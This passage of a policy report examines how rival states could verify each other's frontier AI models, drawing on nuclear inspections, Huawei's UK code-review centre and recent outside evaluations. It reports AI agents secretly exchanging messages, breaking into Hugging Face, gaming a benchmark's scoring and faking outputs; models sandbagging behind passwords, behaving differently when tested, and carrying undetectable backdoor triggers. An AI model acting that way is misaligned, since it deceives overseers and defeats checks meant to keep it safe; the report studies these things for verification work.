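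Both organisations also let the host limit what inspectors see, a practice known as managed access. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design from IAEA inspectors, and the agency eventually agreed to inspect without a full view of the machines. Inspectors could still account for the uranium. An examiner who sees the questions put to a model and its answers, but never its weights, is in a similar position. Other forms of managed access are less suitable for AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another at short notice, but logging off the computers would end an examination of an AI model.

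### Direct and indirect verification

In direct verification, B's inspectors or an agency B belongs to examine A's model. In indirect verification, A's national regulator examines the model, and outsiders check whether the regulator does its job properly.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, checks compliance indirectly and never audits a bank's accounts itself. Officials from several member governments study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and interview supervisors, police and bankers. They grade the country against 40 recommendations and judge how well its system works in practice. All the members then debate the report. Countries with serious gaps may go on a public "grey list". Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an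 average of 7.6% of GDP. The United States and China are both members, so both are familiar with the method.

A would prefer this arrangement for AI because only its own officials would see the secrets. They already have clearances, they can order a company to cooperate, and A can prosecute them if they leak. Foreign visitors would see procedures, staff and perhaps old case files. A request for direct access, by contrast, starts an argument before any testing begins. According to the Asia Society analysis, when Chinese researchers say safety assessments need access to the systems, people in Washington can easily hear this as a demand for American technology.

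B has good reasons to want direct verification anyway. A regulator can catch a company that deceives A's government, but it is much less likely to expose cheating by that government itself. Peer review every few years can also show whether a country generally supervises its companies well, but not whether a particular new model is below the agreed limit.

The two can be combined. Under the standard safeguards agreement, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements. The United Nations brief describes a possible first step for AI, with developers notifying their government or an international body before a large training run. Companies that rent out computing power would check that this notice existed before providing the computing power. If the notices went only to A's government, B would have to trust A to pass them on. B would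 also keep using what Harack and colleagues call unilateral techniques, such as satellite images and spying. These need no cooperation from A, but they reveal little about what a computer is doing.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Several American proposals from 2026 would strengthen the domestic half of an indirect scheme. The SAFE AI Act, still only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November. Maloy says companies should have to show they have done their homework before their most powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the evaluators would test models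 before internal use and again before release, and that the commerce secretary could block a dangerous one. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside laboratories in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

An evaluator who works on site at the company can see models that it never releases and may notice when the version it submits for testing differs from the one its staff use. American nuclear regulators already station resident inspectors at each power plant. They rotate them out after at most seven years, partly to keep them from getting too close to the plant's staff.

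Rivals have accepted resident inspectors too. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors beside a rocket plant in Utah. Inspectors stayed for 13 years, but they mainly checked what left through the gates and could not move freely around the factories. Foreign evaluators inside an AI laboratory would be far more intrusive, and none of the American proposals includes them.

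Two other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to private organisations under government supervision. The July version of Trahan's bill would have a Commerce Department official license and oversee the testers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, adds that Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the testers were still independent of the AI industry. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), questions whether a new private industry is worth building. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

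So far the companies have only made promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess those controls and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

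In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so an auditor may start a month before there is a standard to audit against. IT之家's Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that the "critical areas" the controls should monitor have not yet been fully defined.

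According to The Straits Times, the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. B would learn little from that in any case, because a model that gives excellent help with a weapon may be working as intended.

### Would a rival believe a domestic examiner?

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's model is over the line. An honest examiner would pass 95% of the models below the line and 5% of those above it. If B is sure that the examiner is honest, a pass lowers B's estimate from 30% to about 2%. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that the examiner passes every model from its own country, including A's, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%. A fail raises it to about 89% in both cases, because only an honest examiner would fail A's model.

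A domestic examiner can therefore be quite convincing when it reports something bad for its own country, but B mostly needs to believe good news. A public record of failed models would help, since each failure makes it less likely that the examiner passes everything. However, A could build up such a record by letting a few unimportant models fail.

American policy in 2026 has not made this easier. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports, according to the Asia Society analysis. An executive order that month invited developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, for classified tests of their cyber abilities. The benchmark is also classified, which may be sensible for protecting American secrets, but B cannot rely much on a pass in a test it has never seen. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported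 that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head the White House task force on AI. Beijing would presumably not accept the head of American intelligence as a neutral supervisor, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese examiner that answered to the Ministry of State Security.

B could accept A's examiner for most of the work if B's own experts repeated some of the tests under the agreed secrecy rules. Suppose A's regulator passes twelve models a year, one of which should have failed, and B picks three at random for a joint retest. B has a 25% chance of catching that year's false pass in its sample, and about a 68% chance of picking at least one over four years. That might deter a cautious government, but it leaves B exposed for a long time if a single dangerous model can do the damage. If A makes only four major releases a year,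 B should probably ask to join all four tests and leave the smaller models to the regulator and the random draw.

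## Supervised code review: what Huawei, Microsoft and others show

Governments have been reading foreign companies' secret source code for more than twenty years, though none has yet sent its experts to examine a rival's secret AI model. Source code is the text programmers write, which a program called a compiler turns into working software. Companies guard it for much the same reasons A guards its weights. The best-documented case began in 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where the Chinese company Huawei started paying British experts to look for faults in its equipment.

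### The Cell

Huawei makes equipment that carries calls and internet traffic across national networks. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* puts its July 2019 share at 44% of Britain's full-fibre broadband networks and 35% of its mobile access networks. Ministers worried that China could use the equipment to spy on Britain or cut off its communications. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*, Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) to provide reasonable assurance that this would not happen.

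The centre is nicknamed "the Cell". Garside (2016), reporting from inside it, wrote that visitors gave up their phones at the door and that investigators had closely examined the personal and financial histories of the technicians, who nonetheless worked for Huawei.

Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”* reported that Members of Parliament disliked this arrangement. After a parliamentary committee reviewed it, the government's National Security Adviser recommended a board to oversee the centre, and the board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included officials and telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final word if members disagreed.

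Huawei owned the centre and paid everyone in it, which would normally be a terrible arrangement for an auditor. Britain relied instead on controlling the centre's staff and testing programme. Every permanent employee needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff, and the NCSC approved the list of products to test. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). They produced 30 reports that year, of which 24 covered single products, five covered whole network installations and one covered software quality.

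The centre struggled to find staff with both the skill and the clearance. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre was free of Huawei's influence, using auditors with the same clearance. They looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of tests, the release of reports and whether headquarters cooperated. They did not judge the quality of the technical work, which was the NCSC's job, or check who could get into the building or its computers.

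The audits found no major problems, but they found some smaller ones. In 2020, six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested from Huawei arrived after the agreed deadline. The letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff expired that December, and Huawei was late in issuing a new one. The HCSEC Oversight Board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose what to test. None of this stopped the centre's work, but if A owned the examiner, B would want the examiner's authority and budget to continue automatically if A was late in renewing them.

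### Why reading the code was not enough

Suppose the centre reads a million lines of source code and finds nothing wrong. Huawei could then add one line that accepts a secret password, compile the altered code and send the result to a telephone company. Even an honest review would be useless, because the reviewers would have read a different program from the one in the network.

The software that runs in a network is a binary, a file of instructions for a machine. People can analyse binaries, but it is slow, and the compiler has stripped out most of the names and comments that explain what the code is for. The centre therefore needed to link the source it had read to the binary in use. The method is called binary equivalence, and it works roughly like this:

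1. Huawei gives the centre all the source code for a product, along with the compiler, settings and other tools used to build it.
2. The centre builds the product itself, on its own machines.
3. It compares its binary with the one that Huawei officially released.
4. It compares the official release with the binary that a telephone company has installed.

The two binaries in the third step can differ in a few places without any tampering, because a compiler may, for example, write the date or a folder name into the file. The reviewers still have to explain every difference, because a hidden password check would also show up as one. They also have to examine the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor into programs whose source code is clean.

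The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to hand over everything, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). It sent all the packages again during 2017, seven years after the centre opened, and every one contained more code than before.

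Even with the full code, the builds failed. Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own software, because nobody had kept proper track of what went into it. The build computers had leftovers from earlier jobs on them. Some compilers could produce different output from the same input, and the output of others depended on the machine's settings. Two components with the same version number could contain significantly different code. The centre had described many of these problems in a 2016 report, and Huawei had rejected the findings.

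After much effort on both sides, the engineers rebuilt one product from its source, a piece of broadband equipment, and it was the only product to pass the check. No British company could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

The Strategist's *Huawei*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, concluded that much of the centre's security testing might be irrelevant to the products in British networks. That is probably a little too harsh. The code the centre read was presumably close to the code in use, and the faults it found were real enough for Huawei to fix them. But a close match isn't enough for a reviewer looking for deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur needs to change very little.

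### How the board came to give "only limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to give assurance that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. A year later, the board gave "only limited assurance", for two main reasons. Nobody could trace the code under review to the software in use, and many products relied on another firm's operating system, which would lose ordinary support in 2020 although the products were meant to last longer.

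| Year of testing | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 1, with more under test | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in software quality, but progress on specific faults |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's view of Huawei's engineering got worse as the reviewers looked more closely. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, they found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei had rules against using certain unsafe functions, but some of its code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a search for the unsafe name would miss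 it. The board wrote in 2019 that developers may have been hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

The NCSC did not think the Chinese state was behind these defects. That is only partly reassuring, because a spy can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one and can deny it more easily. The reviewers could not prove that Huawei was innocent, and the board never said they had.

The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that binary equivalence, the link between source code and binary, gives no assurance about quality or security. It only means that reviewers' findings about the code, good or bad, apply to the right software. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each match was still a special project for Britain. The NCSC doubted that this effort would last and wanted Huawei to produce such builds routinely.

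### What ended Huawei's place in 5G

In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in 5G mobile networks. It reversed that decision in July, although the centre had found no backdoor in the meantime. In May the United States had tightened its export rules so that Huawei could no longer get chips made with certain American technology, and the company would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer count on being able to assure the new products, so it had to change its plan for managing the risk.

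American sanctions had also hit the centre directly. Because it was part of Huawei's British company, it was on a US trade blacklist and had trouble buying some of its testing tools. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it in November 2020 into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but still belonged to Huawei. A and B could have the same problem if their examiner depends on chips or software that one of them, or a third country, can withhold.

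According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), ministers ordered 35 telephone and broadband companies in October 2022 to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's reasons included the board's findings on poor engineering, but also China's National Intelligence Law and Chinese cyber attacks. Code review could not have reassured the government about the law or the attacks.

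The same orders kept the centre operating. Companies may keep using some Huawei equipment outside 5G, such as in fixed broadband, but only if the centre, or a substitute the government approves, has evaluated its security risk. The companies must then judge the equipment to be about as secure as comparable products from other makers.

The public now sees much less of this work. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relayed a Telegraph claim that then culture secretary Nadine Dorries had shelved the board's report, and noted that no report had come out since 2021. The government has since closed the board and replaced it with what it calls stronger departmental governance, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

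The company that runs the centre still exists. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* listed it as active in Banbury in 2024, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a less reliable business directory, shows a routine filing from December 2025. Outsiders cannot judge whether its tests are still as thorough as they were in 2020. People without a security clearance relied mainly on the yearly reports for this, so an agreement between A and B should require such reports to be published, and no minister should be able to suspend that requirement alone.

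### Reviewers who can use what they find

A reviewer who finds a flaw can report it or exploit it. The centre in Banbury normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw mattered nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while British operators protected their networks, and the HCSEC Oversight Board confirmed that this happened once in 2019. The auditors also found three cases that year in which Huawei got a report by mistake before the NCSC or the telephone companies did. All three concerned minor flaws, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat.

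Huawei had reason to worry about this arrangement too. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent, also breaks into foreign networks, and Huawei sells similar equipment in many countries where GCHQ might want to do so. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the centre's findings to break into networks, but Huawei could not check.

Microsoft has taken a similar risk with many more governments. It started its Government Security Program in 2003, when several governments were considering switching to Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read. The programme lets approved officials read the source code of Windows and some other products. Microsoft later opened transparency centres in cities including Redmond, Brussels, Singapore and Beijing, where officials can study the code on Microsoft's machines but cannot take it away. Unlike Huawei in Britain, Microsoft decides which products to show.

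China joined in the programme's first weeks, through a body now known as the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American company that tracks hackers, identified this centre as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The ministry has its own hackers who break into Windows computers, so Microsoft had given supervised access to their colleagues.

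The same Chinese centre runs a national database of software flaws. Recorded Future found that the database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, after an average of 13 days against 33, but was often slow to publish those that hackers were likely to use. After this came out, its operators changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries. Recorded Future took the delays as a sign that the ministry was first considering whether to use the flaws itself. That is a plausible reading of the dates, though nobody has publicly tied a particular Chinese attack to code that officials read at Microsoft.

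Russia made code review a condition of sale. Reuters reported in June 2017 that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had let Russian reviewers look at the code of security products such as firewalls. Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, a defence agency, had carried out 28 such reviews in three years, compared with 13 between 1996 and 2013. The reviews took place in "clean rooms", where reviewers could read the code but not copy or alter it. Symantec, an American security company, stopped taking part because it thought one of the testing laboratories was too close to the Russian state.

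In October 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let Echelon, a Russian testing company with military ties, review the code of ArcSight, a program that alerts organisations to attacks on their computers. The Pentagon was also using ArcSight. Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that it had supervised the review at its own site outside Russia, that no code had left the building and that the reviewers had found no backdoors. The supervision may well have been strict, but it could not stop a reviewer from remembering a flaw. In 2018 Congress passed a law that requires suppliers to tell the Pentagon about certain foreign code reviews.

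No one had asked the Pentagon about a review that could have weakened its defences. If A lets B's experts probe a model that A's allies also use, those allies share the risk and might reasonably want to know beforehand.

### Kaspersky and TikTok

Kaspersky is a Russian company that makes antivirus software, which needs deep access to a computer. In September 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the software. Kaspersky announced a transparency programme the following month and opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018. Visitors can read the source code and the software's rules for recognising viruses, and they can rebuild the software to compare it with the version on sale. Kaspersky also moved some of its data processing from Russia to Switzerland. In theory, these measures went further than what Huawei had achieved by then.

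Code review did not prevent a US ban on Kaspersky. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales to American customers, and a ban on updates took effect that September. Kaspersky had offered to let outsiders check its updates, but the department found the offer insufficient. It objected mainly that Russia has legal power over Kaspersky and that antivirus software constantly receives new instructions. Even if a reviewer in Zurich approves one version, the company can send out a different one the next day or stop sending updates.

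TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, tried to fix this with a plan called Project Texas. The American software company Oracle would store American users' data, inspect the app's source code, compile it and send the result to the app stores. This would avoid the problem of binary equivalence, because Oracle would deliver software it had built from the code it inspected and wouldn't need to match anyone else's binary.

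The amount of code was a harder problem. The US government told a court in 2024 that TikTok's code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. By then programmers would have rewritten much of it. The government had never accepted the plan as sufficient, and Congress passed a law that year to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

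In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture, in which ByteDance keeps just under 20%. Oracle owns 15%. It also hosts the recommendation algorithm, which the venture is to retrain on American users' data, and serves as the "trusted security partner" that reviews the code and checks whether the venture keeps to its security terms. Oracle therefore audits a business that it partly owns and that pays it for hosting. It knows the system well and has its own reputation to protect, but a serious fault would now cost it money as an owner. The British used clearances and audits to try to remove this kind of conflict from Banbury.

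### Did the reviews buy time or trust?

The review centres may have given the companies more time in these markets without earning them trust. Huawei sold equipment in Britain for ten years under its centre's scrutiny before the government turned against it. Its 5G equipment must be removed from the country's networks by the end of 2027. Western companies kept their Russian sales for several years by accepting the reviews. The effect is less clear for Kaspersky. Nearly seven years passed between the first American order and the general ban, but Washington might have moved just as slowly without the Zurich centre.

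Code review has a mixed record of building trust. China barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014, eleven years after it got access to Microsoft's code, and has since pushed government offices towards Chinese software. But dozens of governments have joined Microsoft's programme and still buy Windows without public dispute. Most of them were already friendly to the United States, so they may have needed little convincing. No case here between rivals ended with the suspicious government saying it was satisfied.

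That may be the wrong standard, because a review should lower confidence in a badly made product. The Banbury centre was very useful to Britain even as the board's confidence fell, because the NCSC learned where Huawei's equipment was weak and could tell the company what to repair. By the end of 2020, only a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system were still in use and awaiting repair. The NCSC also thought it could direct the repairs itself in an emergency.

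No government could learn from these reviews what another government would order a company to do next year. If B's real fear is that A's leaders will one day break the agreement, reading A's code won't remove it. Frequent reviews could still help B discover a change sooner, which may give it enough time to respond.

### From source code to weights

One part of the Huawei problem is easier for AI. Comparing hashes is enough to confirm that A released the same weights file the examiners tested, so nobody has to rebuild anything. It is harder to show that the machines answering users have loaded that file, though a chip's attestation might help.

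The released product usually includes more than the weights, such as standing instructions that users don't see, filters that block some answers, and tools like a web browser. The company may store the weights at lower precision to save money, which changes every hash and sometimes the model's behaviour. In 2019 the Banbury centre had to analyse five versions of one Huawei base station because four telephone companies were using different ones. A might likewise run one version for the public, another for businesses and a third, with fewer filters, for its army. The agreement would have to list which versions need a test and which differences between them are harmless.

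Binary equivalence is much harder to establish if B wants to trace the weights back to the code and data that produced them. Rebuilding a telephone program takes hours, but retraining a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and probably wouldn't give the same weights. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and chips that work in parallel don't always add in the same order. These small differences grow over a long training run. A could save copies of the model at intervals and let examiners repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training, accepting a small mismatch at the end of each. The examiners would have to decide how much mismatch rounding could explain, much as the centre in Banbury had to explain each difference between two binaries.

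Reviewers of AI models also pose the same danger as reviewers of source code. B's experts might find a wording that gets past A's safeguards, and B could keep it for use after the release. A would want to hear of every such finding immediately, as Huawei usually did, but B may want to hold one back if the model is already in use and B's citizens are exposed. They should agree on that exception in advance and limit the delay to perhaps a few weeks. B has some reason to be honest about what it finds, since tricks that work on one model often work on others and B's own models may have the same weakness.

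The comparison with source code mostly fails when an examiner tries to read the weights themselves. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and a reviewer can search it for a password check. Nobody writes the weights, and reading a trillion of them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Researchers can find patterns in them that correspond to certain ideas or behaviours, which may help an examiner who knows what to look for, but they can't yet certify that a large model contains nothing dangerous.

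Inspection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible number of queries will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, they showed that even someone who reads all the weights and training data can't find it. This second proof does not cover today's large language models, and a cheat might struggle to apply the method to one. Still, B should not treat an inspection of A's weights as proof that they contain no trigger.

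The training code is more useful to read because it is ordinary source code, and B's experts might find a routine in it that teaches a model to fail B's kind of test. But B would need to know that A had actually used this code, and A would be revealing the training methods it most wants to keep secret. A might therefore prefer to withhold the code and let the experts run agreed experiments on the finished model.

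## Letting outsiders study weights without holding them

If A keeps the weights on its own machines and lets B's experts run experiments on them, the experts can learn only what those experiments can show. For some tests, the experts only need to send the model questions and read its answers, but for others they have to examine its internal calculations or train a copy of it further.

Toby Shevlane named this approach structured access in 2022 and presented it as a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it private. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 in roughly this form since 2020. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager concluded that the interfaces sold to customers gave outside researchers too little access, and proposed separate ones for research. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model, but that auditors don't need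 a copy of the weights if they can run their own programs on the owner's machines. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sets out which tests each level of access permits and how to protect a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model during them.

### Four levels of access

| Level | What the examiner can do | A question that needs this level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Ask questions and try to get round refusals | Does the model, as users meet it, give dangerous help? |
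| Probabilities and activations | See how likely each word was, and read or change the numbers inside the model as it works | Was the model close to an answer it did not give? Does it behave well only because it recognises a test? |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy a little further and test it again | Does the model hide an ability that further training brings out? |
| Full weights on the owner's premises | Run any analysis on the file itself | Is this the file A committed to, and what did the last stage of training change in it? |

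Outsiders can learn a lot from a model's answers to prompts. In 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two faults in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that together gave an attacker about an even chance of taking over a user's session. But rare behaviour is hard to find this way. Suppose A's model almost always refuses a question but gives the correct five-word answer once in 100,000 tries. B would need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the interface also shows the probability of each word, B can calculate the answer's probability in one run, but has to type the correct answer into A's machine to do so. For example, five words with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

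Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, and can also strengthen or suppress a pattern and watch what changes. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing patterns linked to recognising a test made the model misbehave more often in some tests. Nobody could have run that experiment with prompts alone. But probes can pick up the wrong pattern, so B should first try them on models whose hidden behaviour it already knows.

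This level also exposes more of A's secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues copied one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only queries to a public interface that returned some information about probabilities.

Fine-tuning is probably the best test for a hidden ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built models that did a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. If A's model improves sharply after 50 examples, too few to teach it the subject, it probably had the ability all along. If the model stays weak, the result is harder to interpret, because the examples may have been poor. B also has to supply worked answers, which are more sensitive than questions if the subject is weapons.

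At the highest level of access, B's experts work at A's site and can hash the weights themselves, trace a behaviour through the network or compare the model with an earlier saved version. They can also try methods that the designers of a remote interface did not anticipate.

None of these levels shows whether A trained the model on questions like B's. To find out, the examiners need training records or conversations with the people who trained it. Casper and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of access, and evaluators have relied on it heavily.

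### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, lets researchers study large models that they could not afford to run. A researcher uses a library called NNsight to write a short program that marks where in the model to read or change activations. The service runs the program on its own computers and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

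The service hosts models whose weights are already public, so it doesn't need to keep them secret. A would need a stricter version, because a program that can save any value could save the weights. A could accept only programs built from approved operations and limit the size of what they return. B's experts would lose some freedom, but they could still run most standard probes.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

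AI companies have given outside evaluators more access than customers get, but much of that additional access has been to text and conversation. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent reports that the UK AI Security Institute had access to internal policies and a safety monitor's reasoning when it tested prototype safeguards. The institute found seven general ways around those safeguards.

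METR's access has grown in a similar way. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI a checklist of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the results. It is sensible to use a cooperative company's answers this way, but B could not rely on A's answers as METR did on OpenAI's.

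METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk using an unredacted copy, a draft of an internal critique, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the access included the models' raw reasoning. One researcher, David Rein, worked inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses a model could exploit, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR (2026) says the depth of access and the breadth of the analysis let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier work.

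Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, such as details of computing and training, but evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The team has six members, who have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

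The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had not prevented METR from publishing this unwelcome finding.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

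In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, sees a danger in relying on judgement like this. Cotra argues that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The objection is weaker in the running example because A and B have already agreed on a test and a threshold, so the examiner needs less discretion than METR did.

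### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

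On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July, when almost all the data came from. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

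Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, so they had six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers as well.

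OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts of the agents' work by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

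For the last visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search that METR could understand. Some were already in the first set. This time METR matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the collection. If 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, METR would have matched at least 99 only about 4% of the time. B could check A's records in the same way if it had a second record to compare them with, though in this case OpenAI supplied both records.

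The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Its summaries of the agents' behaviour tended to favour them, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them. About 7% of the transcripts contained outputs the agents had faked. All the fakes METR noticed were small experiments, but better fakes would have been harder to notice.

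METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word, and METR paraphrased others. The two organisations exchanged drafts and comments for more than three weeks before both published reports on 26 August. METR stated at the start of its report that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

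METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it shows how a company can influence an examiner without making a threat.

### An access agreement in six steps

A and B could borrow from these terms, with less left to goodwill.

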